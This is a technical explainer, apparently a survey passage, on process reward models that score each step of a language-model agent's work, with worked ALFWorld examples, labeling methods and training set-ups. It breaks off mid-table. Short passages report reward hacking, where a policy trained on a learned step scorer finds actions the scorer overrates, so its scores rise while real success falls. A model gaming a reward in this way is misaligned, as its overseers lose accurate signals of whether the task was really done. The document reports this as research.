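# Training process reward models for language-model agents on step scores, and how they transfer to unseen environments

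## What a step-level reward model for an agent does

A process reward model (PRM) for an agent reads a task and the record of what the agent has done so far, and gives each step a numerical score for how promising it is. The agent is a language model that works over several turns. In each turn, it chooses an action, the environment (the software it acts in) carries out the action and returns some text, and the agent reads that text before choosing again. Many environments score only the finished attempt, so an attempt of thirty steps may get a single zero that doesn't show where it went wrong. Step scores are meant to provide that information. They can help choose between actions or whole attempts while the agent runs, and they can be used as a reward to train the agent.

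Two models take part, and it helps to keep them apart. The policy chooses the actions; the PRM only scores them.

### One household task in six steps

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned simulated household chores into text games. The agent types short commands such as "go to", "take" and "heat", and reads a stock sentence in reply. If a command fails, the reply is "Nothing happens". One of the six types of chore is to heat an object and put it somewhere. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) gives the example of heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A good run could go like this.

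| Step | Action | What the environment returns | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | You see a cabinet 1, a countertop 1, a fridge 1 and a microwave 1. Task: heat some mug and put it in cabinet. | |
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | On the countertop 1, you see a cup 1 and a mug 1. | 0.60 |
| 2 | take mug 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the mug 1. | 0.70 |
| 3 | go to microwave 1 | The microwave 1 is closed. | 0.80 |
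| 4 | heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | You heat the mug 1. | 0.90 |
| 5 | go to cabinet 1 | On the cabinet 1, you see a vase 1. | 0.95 |
| 6 | put mug 1 in cabinet 1 | You put the mug 1 in the cabinet 1. Final reward: 1. | 1.00 |

The replies follow ALFWorld's templates, slightly shortened. The scores are made up. Each represents the probability that a middling policy completes the task from that point in this one game, where the mug is always on the countertop.

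The policy's input before each choice depends on the set-up. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the policy the task, the two most recent observations and actions, the current observation and a list of available commands. The policy writes out some reasoning and then picks a command. The reasoning and command together make one step, which gets a single score regardless of its length.

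### Q-value, state value and advantage

Defining "promising" exactly requires some notation. Let u be the task instruction, o₀ the first observation, aₜ the action at step t and oₜ the observation that follows. The state sₜ is everything recorded before step t, so s₁ = (u, o₀) and sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention, which suits environments the agent can only partly observe, such as one where the contents of a drawer are unknown until someone opens it. The trajectory τ = (u, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, a₆, o₆) records the complete attempt. The environment then returns a final reward r(τ) between 0 and 1.

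In ALFWorld that reward is normally all or nothing. *ECOS* (2026) describes a failed run on a similar task, which required a hot mug for the coffee machine. The agent found only a cup and heated it instead. Shridhar and colleagues also report a softer measure, the share of a goal's conditions the agent has met. Heating the wrong object would score a third on that measure, but it scores zero on the plain success test.

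The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected final reward after taking action a in state s and then following policy π. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Q-value is the probability of success. In the table, Q(s₂, take mug 1) = 0.70, so about 70 out of 100 runs that continue from that step under the same policy would end with a hot mug in the cabinet.

The state value V(s) is the average of the Q-values over the actions the policy might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each one:

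V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Suppose that at the countertop the policy takes the mug with probability 0.8 and the cup with probability 0.2. An ALFWorld agent can hold only one object at a time, a rule that the agents in *AutoManual* (2024) learned by trial and error, so taking the cup sets the agent back. If taking the mug has a Q-value of 0.70 and taking the cup has a Q-value of 0.20, then V(s₂) = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

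The advantage of an action is its value minus that average, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It is +0.10 for the mug and −0.40 for the cup. The mug's advantage is small because this policy usually takes the mug.

V(s₂) is 0.60, the same as the score of step 1. The value of a new state equals the Q-value of the step that led to it if an action always has the same result and no reward arrives before the end. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) relies on this to compute a step's advantage by subtracting the previous step's score from its own, here 0.70 − 0.60. Choudhury does not assume this, and describes agents as working in environments whose responses are unknown and partly random. In such environments, the difference reflects luck as well as the quality of the step. If an agent opens a drawer and happens to find the mug, its chances of success rise, and the subtraction counts that rise toward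 the advantage of the next step.

Both quantities also depend on the policy. In an example from *ReAct* (2022), an agent that has to clean a knife picks it up and tries to clean it before going to the sink. The environment returns "Nothing happens." The mistake uses only one step of a budget that published experiments set at 30 or 50, but this agent keeps repeating the same commands and never recovers. For a policy that responds to the message by going to the sink, the Q-value would hardly drop at the same mistake.

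Not every published "step score" is a plain Q-value. Choudhury multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so long routes score lower. With γ = 0.95, certain success five steps away scores about 0.77. Xia and colleagues score the state that a step leads to, so the action has to be carried out first, whereas Choudhury scores an action before the agent takes it. Fan and colleagues ask a ready-made model whether the step made progress, and use the probability of a yes as the score. On ALFWorld runs that mixed expert and random actions, taking an object named in the task averaged 0.916 and taking some other object averaged 0.074. A first visit to a place averaged 0.436 and a return visit averaged 0.170. These scores don't estimate final success, since an agent may retrace its steps on a task it is almost sure to finish.

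### Outcome models, process models and the trouble with "correct"

An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts one number for a finished trajectory, an estimate of whether the attempt met the instruction. A PRM predicts a number at every step. Suppose the agent in the kitchen takes the cup, heats it and puts it in the cabinet. A good ORM gives the whole run a low score, while a good PRM gives 0.60 for the walk to the countertop and 0.20 for taking the cup, which shows that taking the cup was the mistake.

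Step-level reward models come from work on checking mathematical solutions. Xi and colleagues trace the idea to Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, in 2023. OpenAI released the 2023 work with PRM800K, a dataset of step labels, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). People supplied the labels at first, but later projects produced them automatically by having a model finish the solution from each step and checking the answer. Work on agents followed in 2025, with Choudhury's paper in February, AgentRM from Xia and colleagues, and the paper by Xi and colleagues in November. Choudhury and Xi both call their method AgentPRM, but the two methods are different. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (June 2026) still described PRMs as explored mostly in mathematics.

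A step in algebra can be labeled correct or incorrect because each line either follows from the lines above it or does not. Xi and colleagues argue that an agent's actions have no such clear-cut correctness. On a website, clicking the wrong link does little harm if the back button works. In a household search from *State-OPD* (2026), the agent looks through five cabinets and finds vases and a bowl but no mug before it opens the sixth. Checking those five cabinets was reasonable even though the mug wasn't there.

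To post a comment, an agent may first have to leave the page and log in, which takes it further from where the comment goes. Xi and colleagues use this example to argue that a PRM should learn advantages as well as Q-values. The example seems to support only a weaker claim, that a PRM should not score a step by how close the agent looks to its goal. An accurate Q-value already credits the login, because the policy cannot succeed without it.

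An agent cannot always recover from a mistake. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* points out that an agent cannot unsend an email and often cannot restore a deleted file. Such steps can be as final as an error in a proof, and a PRM trained only on shopping sites and toy kitchens will have seen few of them.

### Choosing between attempts, choosing between steps, and training

In Best-of-N, the policy makes N complete attempts at the same task, the reward model scores each, and the highest-scoring attempt becomes the answer. A PRM produces many scores per attempt, so it needs a rule for reducing them to one. Xi and colleagues use the score of the last step. The PRM then acts as an ORM, and its scores for earlier steps don't affect the choice.

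Choudhury uses the same name for a different method. At each turn his policy proposes N candidate actions, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. This needs no second attempt and no way to rewind the environment. Q-values and advantages also rank the candidates identically, because all the candidates start from the same state and the advantage subtracts the same V(s) from each Q-value.

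Beam search sits in between. It keeps several partial attempts alive and prunes them as it goes. Xia and colleagues describe it with two numbers, W₁ for the partial attempts to keep and W₂ for the actions to try from each. With both set to 2, the mug task would run as follows:

1. Sample four first actions and carry each out in its own copy of the kitchen.
2. Score the four resulting states with the PRM.
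3. Keep the two best and drop the others.
4. From each survivor, sample two next actions, which again gives four states to score.
5. Repeat until every surviving attempt has ended, and return the one with the highest final score.

Xia and colleagues set both numbers to 5, so each round tries 25 actions, and a six-step task would take 150. Five complete attempts of the same length would take 30. The method also needs an environment that can be copied or reset, such as a simulator rather than a live inbox. Choudhury rejects beam search for agents on related grounds, because nobody can list the future states in advance when the environment's responses are uncertain.

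The difference between Q-value and advantage matters here because the candidates come from different states. Suppose one partial attempt's value has just risen from 0.85 to 0.90 and another's from 0.40 to 0.70. Ranking by Q-value favours the first, while ranking by advantage favours the second because it gained more. Xi and colleagues worry that using Q-values alone makes the search stick to attempts that already look good. Their model still outputs a Q-value, but they add a second term to its training loss that penalises errors in the differences between neighbouring steps.

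The same scores can train the policy. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the policy make a group of attempts at each task and reinforces the actions taken in the better ones. If every attempt fails, the outcomes provide no training signal. This happened in 9 of 16 task groups in Fan and colleagues' first round on ALFWorld. To address this, they subtract the group's average step score from each step's score, divide the difference by the spread of the scores, and add the result to the advantage that GRPO computes. A useful step in a failed attempt then still gets some credit.

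Choudhury goes further and trains the policy to maximise the PRM's score. Each round collects attempts from the current policy, trains a PRM on them, and updates the policy to choose actions with high predicted Q-values, with a penalty for straying far from the previous policy. Three rounds raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 64.9% to 88.1%, and choosing among 16 candidates per turn raised it to 91.0%.

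Training on a learned score can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy finds actions that the PRM overrates. When Choudhury trained a policy using a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% late in training while the PRM's scores kept rising.

### The environments, and four kinds of novelty

A small set of environments recurs in this literature.

- ALFWorld: household chores in text, as above.
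- WebShop: a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to find and buy the item that an instruction describes.
- ScienceWorld: science experiments in a simulated world, again through text commands.
- BabyAI: simple instructions to carry out in a small grid of rooms.
- Jericho: a collection of text adventure games.
- PDDL games: planning puzzles specified in PDDL, a formal language for objects, actions and goals.
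- Maze: finding a way through a maze from text descriptions.
- TextWorld: an engine that generates text games, and the one on which ALFWorld runs.
- BlocksWorld: a classic planning puzzle about restacking blocks into a required arrangement.
- Tool-use tasks: looking up weather, films or academic records (ToolQuery), and editing to-do lists or spreadsheets (ToolOperation).

In the tests by Xia and colleagues, the final reward in Maze and one version of ALFWorld indicates only success or failure, while in the other environments it measures how much of the task the agent completed. With a graded reward, a Q-value is an expected score rather than a probability of success.

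"Generalisation" can refer to four kinds of change between a reward model's training and its use. The task may be new but the environment known, such as cooling a mug after training on heating one. The commands or wording may change, as when a kitchen environment accepts "warm up" instead of "heat". The reward model may score a different agent. Xia and colleagues train theirs on the behaviour of a policy with 8 billion parameters, then use it to guide one with 70 billion, which makes different kinds of mistakes. Finally, the environment itself may be new, with its own commands, replies and success test. Xia and colleagues collect training data in WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and test on six other environments, including Maze and Jericho.

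Labels in the papers do not always match these distinctions. Fan and colleagues report that a widely used WebShop codebase shuffles the goal list differently for each environment, so 91% of the goals in a validation environment are also training goals for a given group of training environments. A score on that split is weak evidence of performance even on new tasks.

ALFWorld's "unseen" split needs similar care. The "seen" set has 140 tasks in rooms used for training, with the objects moved around. The "unseen" set has 134 tasks in rooms absent from training, with different furniture and layouts, and Choudhury calls such games out-of-distribution. The commands, stock replies and types of chore stay the same. A good result on the unseen set is therefore evidence about new rooms in a known environment, but not about how the same PRM would do in WebShop.

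## Where the step scores come from

Most agent environments give one reward at the end of an attempt, but a PRM needs a target score for every step in its training data. Xi and colleagues compare seven reward models for agents, including their own, and all seven compute their targets from final rewards rather than human labels. The methods differ in how much extra play they need and what the targets mean.

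### Playing on from a step

The most direct way to score a step is to stop after it, let a policy finish the task several times, and average the final rewards. Each continuation is a rollout. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, did this for agents before the PRM papers of 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on successful attempts by GPT-4, and used the result as a fixed "scorer" that plays N = 5 rollouts from each step. The label is

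Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ r(τᵢ)

where τ₁ to τ_N are the completed attempts. The last step of an attempt needs no rollouts, because the environment has already returned its reward.

If four of five rollouts after "take mug 1" end with a hot mug in the cabinet, the step gets a score of 0.8. With only five rollouts, the score has a standard error of about 0.20 when the true chance of success is 0.70, so scores of 0.4 or 1.0 would not be surprising.

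Such labels can be checked on WebShop, because earlier researchers wrote a scoring rule for each of its pages. Xiong and colleagues compared pairs of actions from the same state, leaving out pairs whose rollout scores differed by 0.35 or less. The rollouts ranked the actions in the same order as the rule up to 82% of the time. More rollouts improved agreement, but on WebShop five did about as well as larger numbers.

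The number of actions needed to label an attempt grows with the square of its length. Labeling every step of a 20-step attempt with five rollouts takes about 950 further actions, if each rollout is as long as what remained of the original. Xiong and colleagues report that their method took three times as long to train as an earlier one that compares only whole attempts, and raised the WebShop score from 67.4 to 71.3. When they replaced fresh rollouts with predictions from a reward model trained on 70,000 labeled actions, the score rose to 68.9, less than half the gain from fresh rollouts.

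### One success or an average

Some projects give each step a yes-or-no label, counting it as good if any rollout from it succeeds. *AgentPro* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ALFWorld in which the task is to examine a mug under a desk lamp. By its third step, the agent has opened a drawer and found only a CD. Two of the three rollouts from there find the mug and the lamp. The other picks up an alarm clock by mistake and is still looking at it at step 50. The step gets a plus, whereas averaging the three outcomes would give it 0.67.

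The procedure that Deng and colleagues call Monte Carlo tree search plays separate continuations without building a tree. It stops at the first success, which reduces the amount of play needed.

The price of the rule shows up when two actions differ in quality. If a step has a true chance of success q, at least one of N rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For the two actions at the countertop in the mug task, this gives:

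| Action | True chance of success | Chance of a good label, 3 rollouts | Chance of a good label, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| take mug 1 | 0.70 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| take cup 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

With 16 rollouts, the right object and the wrong one almost always get the same label. Extra rollouts make an average more accurate, but under this labeling rule they erase the difference between a good step and a poor one the agent can recover from. The rule comes from work on mathematics. In agent tasks, it separates steps after which the task can still be completed from steps after which it can't, so it is little help in choosing between a mug and a cup.

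### Averaging attempts that overlap

Choudhury never restarts from the middle of an attempt. He has the policy try the same task many times from the beginning and files every attempt under each state-action pair it passed through. The label averages over the attempts filed under a pair:

Q̂(s, a) = (1/|G(s, a)|) · Σ_{τ ∈ G(s, a)} Σₖ₌ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · rₖ

G(s, a) is the set of attempts that reached state s and took action a there, and t is the step at which they did so. The reward at step k is rₖ, which is usually zero until the end. The labels are then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

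Suppose three attempts at the mug task begin with "go to countertop 1" and "take mug 1". One succeeds at step 6, another succeeds at step 10, and the third runs out of moves. The successes come four and eight steps after step 2, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 they count as 0.81 and 0.66. The label for step 2, before rescaling, is (0.81 + 0.66 + 0)/3 = 0.49. Without the discount, it would be 0.67.

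The three attempts diverge after step 2. Because a state contains the whole history, attempts that have diverged can't share a state again, so every later label comes from a single attempt. If the third agent walked sensibly to the microwave before getting lost, the steps of that walk still score zero. Repeated states seem to be rare in practice. When Choudhury tried training on comparisons between actions from the same state, he had to discard every state that the policy had visited only once, which left far fewer. The PRM itself then has to do most of the averaging, by learning from many similar steps with different outcomes.

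This takes a lot of attempts. Choudhury collects 10,000 per round, and in one experiment at that size the policy he trained on the PRM's scores fell from 64% success to 32% before recovering. He puts this down to noise in the PRM. His remedy was to mix a second quantity into the labels:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

Here μ is a reference policy with 65% success, and A^μ is the advantage of the action when μ takes the remaining actions. The estimate of A^μ comes from about 70,000 of μ's attempts. With α = 0.5, training was much steadier and reached 82% success. The mixed label is no longer any single policy's chance of success, so it can help rank actions but shouldn't be read as a probability.

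### Tree search

Tree search is meant to concentrate rollouts where they are most informative. Xia and colleagues build one tree per training task. Each node is a state with a visit count N and a value V, and each branch is an action. The search repeats four stages 40 times.

1. Selection: start at the first state and keep moving to the child with the highest V(child) + c · √(ln N(parent) / (1 + N(child))), with c = 0.5, until a state with no children comes up.
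2. Expansion: sample five next actions from the policy, merge identical ones, and carry out the rest.
3. Simulation: from each new state, play one rollout in which the policy always picks its likeliest output. The final reward becomes the new state's value.
4. Back-up: pass the new values up the tree and update every state on the way.

The square-root term in the selection rule favors children with few visits. Suppose a parent has 10 visits and two children, one with a value of 0.6 after 6 visits and the other with a value of 0.4 after 1. Their selection scores are 0.89 and 0.94, so the search selects the second child despite its lower value.

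If expansion has produced k̂ new states with values V₁ to V_k̂, the back-up is

V ← (V · N + V₁ + … + V_k̂) / (N + k̂), and N ← N + k̂

If a state has a value of 0.4 after 5 visits and gains two new children worth 1 and 0, its value becomes (0.4 × 5 + 1 + 0)/(5 + 2) = 3/7, or about 0.43, and its visit count rises to 7. At the end, Xia and colleagues drop every state with fewer than 3 visits and train on the values of the others.

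Building one tree takes up to 200 rollouts, five for each of 40 iterations, although the program stores and reuses the states that rollouts pass through. The trees covered about 12,100 tasks and produced roughly 48,000 training states, about four per task.

These values are not quite the V(s) defined earlier, which weights each action by how often the policy takes it. Suppose the policy proposes the mug four times and the cup once. After merging there are two children, and the back-up counts them equally. If their values were 0.70 and 0.20, the state's estimate would be pulled toward 0.45 instead of 0.60. Selection has the opposite effect, because the search returns more often to promising branches and their results enter the average more often. The filter on visits probably also removes many bad states, since the search tends not to revisit them, and a PRM needs them in its training data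 too.

*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a maximum. A step's label is its immediate reward plus γ times the label of its best child, so a step with no immediate reward and children labelled 1 and 0 gets a label of γ. The label estimates how well an agent could do from that step if it always chose the best continuation found so far. This suits a PRM that will later choose among actions, but it also means that one lucky rollout gives a high label to every step that led to it. To limit the number of rollouts, *QLASS* branches only in the first three to five steps and stops expanding a branch once it has ended in zero reward. A sensible step can therefore keep a label of zero because its only sampled continuation failed.

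Choudhury decided against tree search because each expansion has to wait for the results of the previous one, whereas separate attempts can run in parallel.

### Learning from later predictions

Xi and colleagues also use only complete attempts, 16 per task. They compute a target for each step by combining the attempt's outcome with the partly trained PRM's current predictions for the steps along the way. This is a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which learns from the change between successive predictions. They add up the changes using generalised advantage estimation.

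Let Mₜ be the PRM's current prediction for step t. The TD residual is the change from one prediction to the next, plus any reward received:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁

The estimated advantage adds up the residuals from this step to the end, with less weight on later ones, and the target is that advantage on top of the previous step's prediction:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Q̂ₜ = Âₜ + Mₜ₋₁

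Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. For the last step, they skip the formula and use the outcome reward as the target. Without this exception, the formula would add the final reward to the PRM's estimate of that reward. The example below makes the same correction by setting the last residual to the outcome minus the previous prediction.

This example covers the last three steps of the mug task, with γ = 1 and an assumed current PRM score of 0.50 for the step before them.

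| Step | Current prediction | Residual | Advantage | Target after success | Target after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, heat mug 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 5, go to cabinet 1 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 6, put mug 1 in cabinet 1 | not used | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For the successful run, the calculation works backward from step 6, which has an advantage of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Step 5 has a residual of −0.05, so its advantage is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.38. Adding the previous prediction of 0.60 gives a target of 0.98. Step 4 has a residual of 0.10, so its advantage is 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.38 = 0.46. Adding the previous prediction of 0.50 gives a target of 0.96.

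When the formula is multiplied out, the target for step 4 is 5% the PRM's own prediction for that step, just under 5% its prediction for step 5, and 90% the outcome of this attempt. Near the end of an attempt, the target is therefore mostly the outcome, and heating the right mug gets 0.06 if the agent later drops the task. Other attempts at the same task correct for this. A PRM trained on targets of 0.96 and 0.06 for nearly the same step learns to predict a value between them, near the share of attempts that succeeded.

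The targets for earlier steps depend more on predictions. The outcome contributes 77% of the target for the first step of a six-step WebShop attempt and 38% for the first step of a 20-step BabyAI attempt. Predictions vary less than outcomes, but they are often wrong early in training, and their errors carry over into the targets. Xi and colleagues recompute the targets with the current model as training goes on.

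They compared this with rollout labels, using a policy with 3 billion parameters:

| Environment and labels | Tokens sampled | Best-of-64 | Beam search, 8 kept × 8 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, rollouts | 1.9× | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| WebShop, TD | 1.0× | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI, rollouts | 2.8× | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| BabyAI, TD | 1.0× | 94.4 | 89.8 |

The savings are plausible and should grow with task length. Sixteen rollouts from every step of a T-step attempt take about (T − 1)/2 times as many actions as sixteen complete attempts. That ratio is about 2 for a five-step task and 14.5 for a thirty-step one.

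The scores are weaker evidence. The tests used 100 WebShop tasks and 90 BabyAI tasks, so most of the score gaps amount to one or two tasks, and only the one for WebShop beam search is larger. The rollout labels also counted a step as good if any of its 16 rollouts succeeded, and under that rule taking the cup gets a good label 97% of the time. They covered one attempt per task, while the TD labels covered 16. The experiment shows that TD labels beat a crude kind of rollout label with less compute, but not how they would compare with averaged rollouts.

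*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of the blending. It trained step-scoring models on 80,000 attempts at fixing issues in code repositories and varied λ, which controls the blend. The best setting was λ = 0.7, which beat both λ = 1, where each step's target is the discounted outcome of its own attempt, and λ = 0, where the target depends only on the next prediction.

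Success rose as the discount factor γ approached 1. With a lower γ, agents guided by the scores made shorter attempts and tended to skip steps such as reproducing the bug or running the tests. Discounting the labels lowers the value of these steps because they take time and bring no reward of their own.

### Whose success the label predicts

Like any Q-value, a rollout label depends on the policy that continues from the step. Suppose a strong policy succeeds 90% of the time after taking the mug and 50% after taking the cup, while a weak policy succeeds 10% and 4% of the time. With the weak policy, the correct step gets a label near the bottom of the scale. The two actions are also hard to tell apart, because five rollouts after the correct step would all fail 59% of the time. A policy that never finishes the task gives every step a label of zero.

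When Xiong and colleagues compared models as scorers, using the same number of rollouts for each, the model that was best at WebShop, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, also ordered WebShop actions most accurately. But a better policy can't improve the labels indefinitely. A policy that recovered from every mistake would give nearly every step a label of 1, and its rollouts would no longer show which steps were mistakes.

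This is why Xia and colleagues first fine-tune their 8-billion-parameter policy on a quarter of the expert attempts. The fine-tuned policy scores 61.4 on WebShop, 71.6 on ALFWorld and 66.6 on ScienceWorld. It is not far behind an untuned 70-billion-parameter model on the first two, and it takes much less compute to run.

The policy also changes during training, so old labels describe an earlier version of it. Choudhury avoids this by collecting fresh attempts in each round. Zainullina and colleagues instead pool attempts from successive versions of their policy and include a version identifier in the scoring model's prompt, so that the model can give the same step a different value for each version.

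Using the scores to choose actions causes a further mismatch. When Zainullina and colleagues let their model choose among candidate actions, its average scores for attempts that eventually failed rose. This resembles the reward hacking described earlier, because labels from unguided play contain few examples of where the overrated actions lead. They suggest retraining the model on the attempts that guided search produces.

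### When there is no way back to the middle

Plain rollouts and tree search both need to return to an intermediate state. In a text game with fixed responses, a program can do this by restarting and replaying the first few commands, but many real tasks don't allow that. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if a program can't save its state at an arbitrary moment and load it later, and each action changes that state in place.

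Coding agents, for example, commonly work in Docker containers, which are isolated software environments. A checkpointing tool for containers exists, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve shared memory or the channels between running processes, and background processes may lose their links to the processes that started them. Replaying every action in a fresh container is slow when the actions include compiling and testing. It can also end in a different state, because results may depend on the clock, the order in which processes run, or outside services.

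Methods that use complete attempts still work in such an environment. Choudhury's averaging gains little there unless separate attempts repeat exactly the same actions, which TD targets don't require. Such repeats are less likely with long code edits than with short commands like "go to countertop 1".

This obstacle is now smaller for coding agents. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, save snapshots of the whole running machine, including databases and services, and start new agents from them. In one task they built, part of the progress was stored in a database outside the code repository. Agents that started from the snapshot solved it in 4 of 5 tries, while agents that started from the saved code changes alone, or from scratch, never solved it.

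Graviet and Shah used the snapshots to search for solutions. Using their set-up to label steps would distort the labels, because the new agent gets the restored machine but an empty context, and has to rediscover what the previous agent had learned. In one case it used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 over 11. The state that a PRM scores includes the history of the attempt, so rollouts for labeling would have to restore that history along with the machine, or they would undervalue the step. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo anything outside the sandbox, such as an order on a live website.

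### Progress along an expert's route

Expert demonstrations can provide labels without any rollouts. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give step t of a T-step expert attempt the label t/T, and every step of a random policy's attempt the label zero. The six steps of the mug task would get 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00. They produced about 350,000 training trajectories this way and also built a benchmark on the same labels.

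This score is the fraction of the expert's route that the agent has completed. It avoids the weaknesses of a labeling policy because it doesn't predict success, but it treats all steps as equally important. Picking up the right object counts as much as walking to the cabinet. If an expert searches five empty cabinets before finding the mug, each of those steps counts as progress, and the first step scores much lower than it would if the expert had found the mug right away.

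A model could also learn to count steps and ignore what happened in them. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues add random actions to the ends of expert attempts and label them with the environment's own reward, so that a longer record doesn't always mean a higher score. Identical steps can still get different labels. A random agent sometimes begins with "go to countertop 1" and gets 0 for that step, though the same step gets 0.17 in the expert's attempt. The data also has little between expert and random play, so it doesn't show agents making mistakes and recovering from them, as real agents do.

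Choudhury's InversePRM trains a PRM from expert demonstrations without using final rewards. It labels transitions from expert attempts as positive and transitions from the learning policy's attempts as negative, then trains the PRM to tell them apart by the drop in predicted value from one step to the next. On ALFWorld, one round with 10,000 expert attempts raised the policy from 64.9% to 82.8%, while one round with outcome rewards and 70,000 attempts reached 73.9%.

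The expert was an 8-billion-parameter agent with a 91.0% success rate. It was trained with feedback from GPT-4o, which means much of the effort came earlier. The negative marks also become less accurate as the policy improves, because a growing share of its steps are good but still count as negative.

### Labels written by models and people

A language model or a person can read the attempt and judge each step. Lin and colleagues describe 2024 work on web navigation by Putta and colleagues that combines values from tree search with scores written by a language model. Lin and colleagues present their own method's independence from a strong proprietary model as an advantage. Fan and colleagues' probability that a step made progress, described earlier, is also a label of this kind. Judging a step this way requires no further play and no way to reset the environment. The label is a judgment of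 the step and, unlike a rollout label, isn't tied to how often any particular policy succeeds afterwards.

The instructions to the judge largely determine what the label means. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for agents that operate a computer through its screen, annotators marked whether a step contributed positively to the attempt's success. They deliberately included bad steps from successful attempts and good steps from failed ones, which a label copied from the final outcome would get wrong. There were 182 good and 164 bad steps in all. The annotators found redundant actions much harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones, although redundant actions did less harm.

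Steps seem harder to judge than results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tracked how well successive versions of an automatic judge agreed with human labels. In all three settings, the judge agreed with the labels less on process than on outcome, which the paper attributes to process judgments being more subjective.

In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) had two models label the same records of agents answering questions, asking each model what a human annotator would be asked. The models agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which these figures imply would be about 50%. The models' close agreement doesn't establish that the labels are right, because both models can make the same mistake.

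Language models that label steps may share a tendency to be too lenient. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested 20 language models against human labels for the steps of tool-using agents, and found that models can lean toward positive labels and have trouble recognising neutral steps. A PRM trained on such labels would learn to give high scores to steps that achieve nothing, such as opening the same cabinet twice. Rollouts would give some of these steps lower scores, because a wasted step leaves the agent with fewer moves.

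## Putting a scalar output on a language model

A PRM usually starts as a chat model, which can already read instructions, commands and replies. It must be changed to output a number for each step instead of text.

### From the next word to one number

A language model has two parts. The backbone, which makes up most of the network, reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector called the hidden state at each position. A final layer turns that vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. In Llama 3 8B, which Xia and colleagues use as both policy and PRM, the hidden state has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

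To build a PRM, a developer removes or bypasses the final layer and attaches a scalar head:

r = w · h + b

The scalar head computes a step's score as w·h + b, where h is the hidden state at the step's last token, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a single number. For Llama 3 8B, the head has 4,097 parameters, compared with about 8 billion in the rest of the model. Its weights start out random, so its scores are meaningless before training. Training adjusts w and b, and usually the rest of the model as well.

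The head reads the last token's vector because it is the only one that can reflect the whole step. These models are causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier text. The code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) looks up the last token that isn't padding, the filler that makes all sequences in a batch equally long, so that the head doesn't score the filler.

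Some developers use a small network instead of a single linear layer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert a special marker token after each step of a mathematical solution and learn its embedding during training. A two-layer network takes the hidden state at the marker as input and outputs two numbers, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". A softmax turns these into probabilities, and the probability of "correct" equals the sigmoid of the "correct" number minus the "incorrect" one.

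A sigmoid can also follow the plain linear head:

p = σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

A sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so raw scores of 0, 2 and 4 become 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The order stays the same, so the top candidate doesn't change when the scores are used only for ranking. But the two equal gaps of 2 become 0.38 and 0.10, which affects averaging scores over an attempt, subtracting neighbouring scores to get an advantage, and training a policy on the scores. Without a sigmoid, the head can output 1.1 or −0.2, which is impossible as a probability of success but harmless in a ranking. Whether the sigmoid's output can be read as a probability of success depends on the targets and the loss.

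### Scoring every step in one pass

In a causal model, the hidden state at the end of step 3 is the same whether or not steps 4 to 6 follow. One pass through the model over a whole attempt is therefore enough to read the head's output at the end of every step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematical solutions in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They join the steps with blank lines and read the hidden state at the last token of each blank line.

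An agent's record alternates between the agent's text and the environment's replies. For the start of the mug task, with the made-up scores from the earlier table as targets, the training data would look like this:

| Text | Position in the loss | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Task and first observation | none | |
| go to countertop 1 | last token | 0.60 |
| On the countertop 1, you see a cup 1 and a mug 1. | none | |
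| take mug 1 from countertop 1 | last token | 0.70 |
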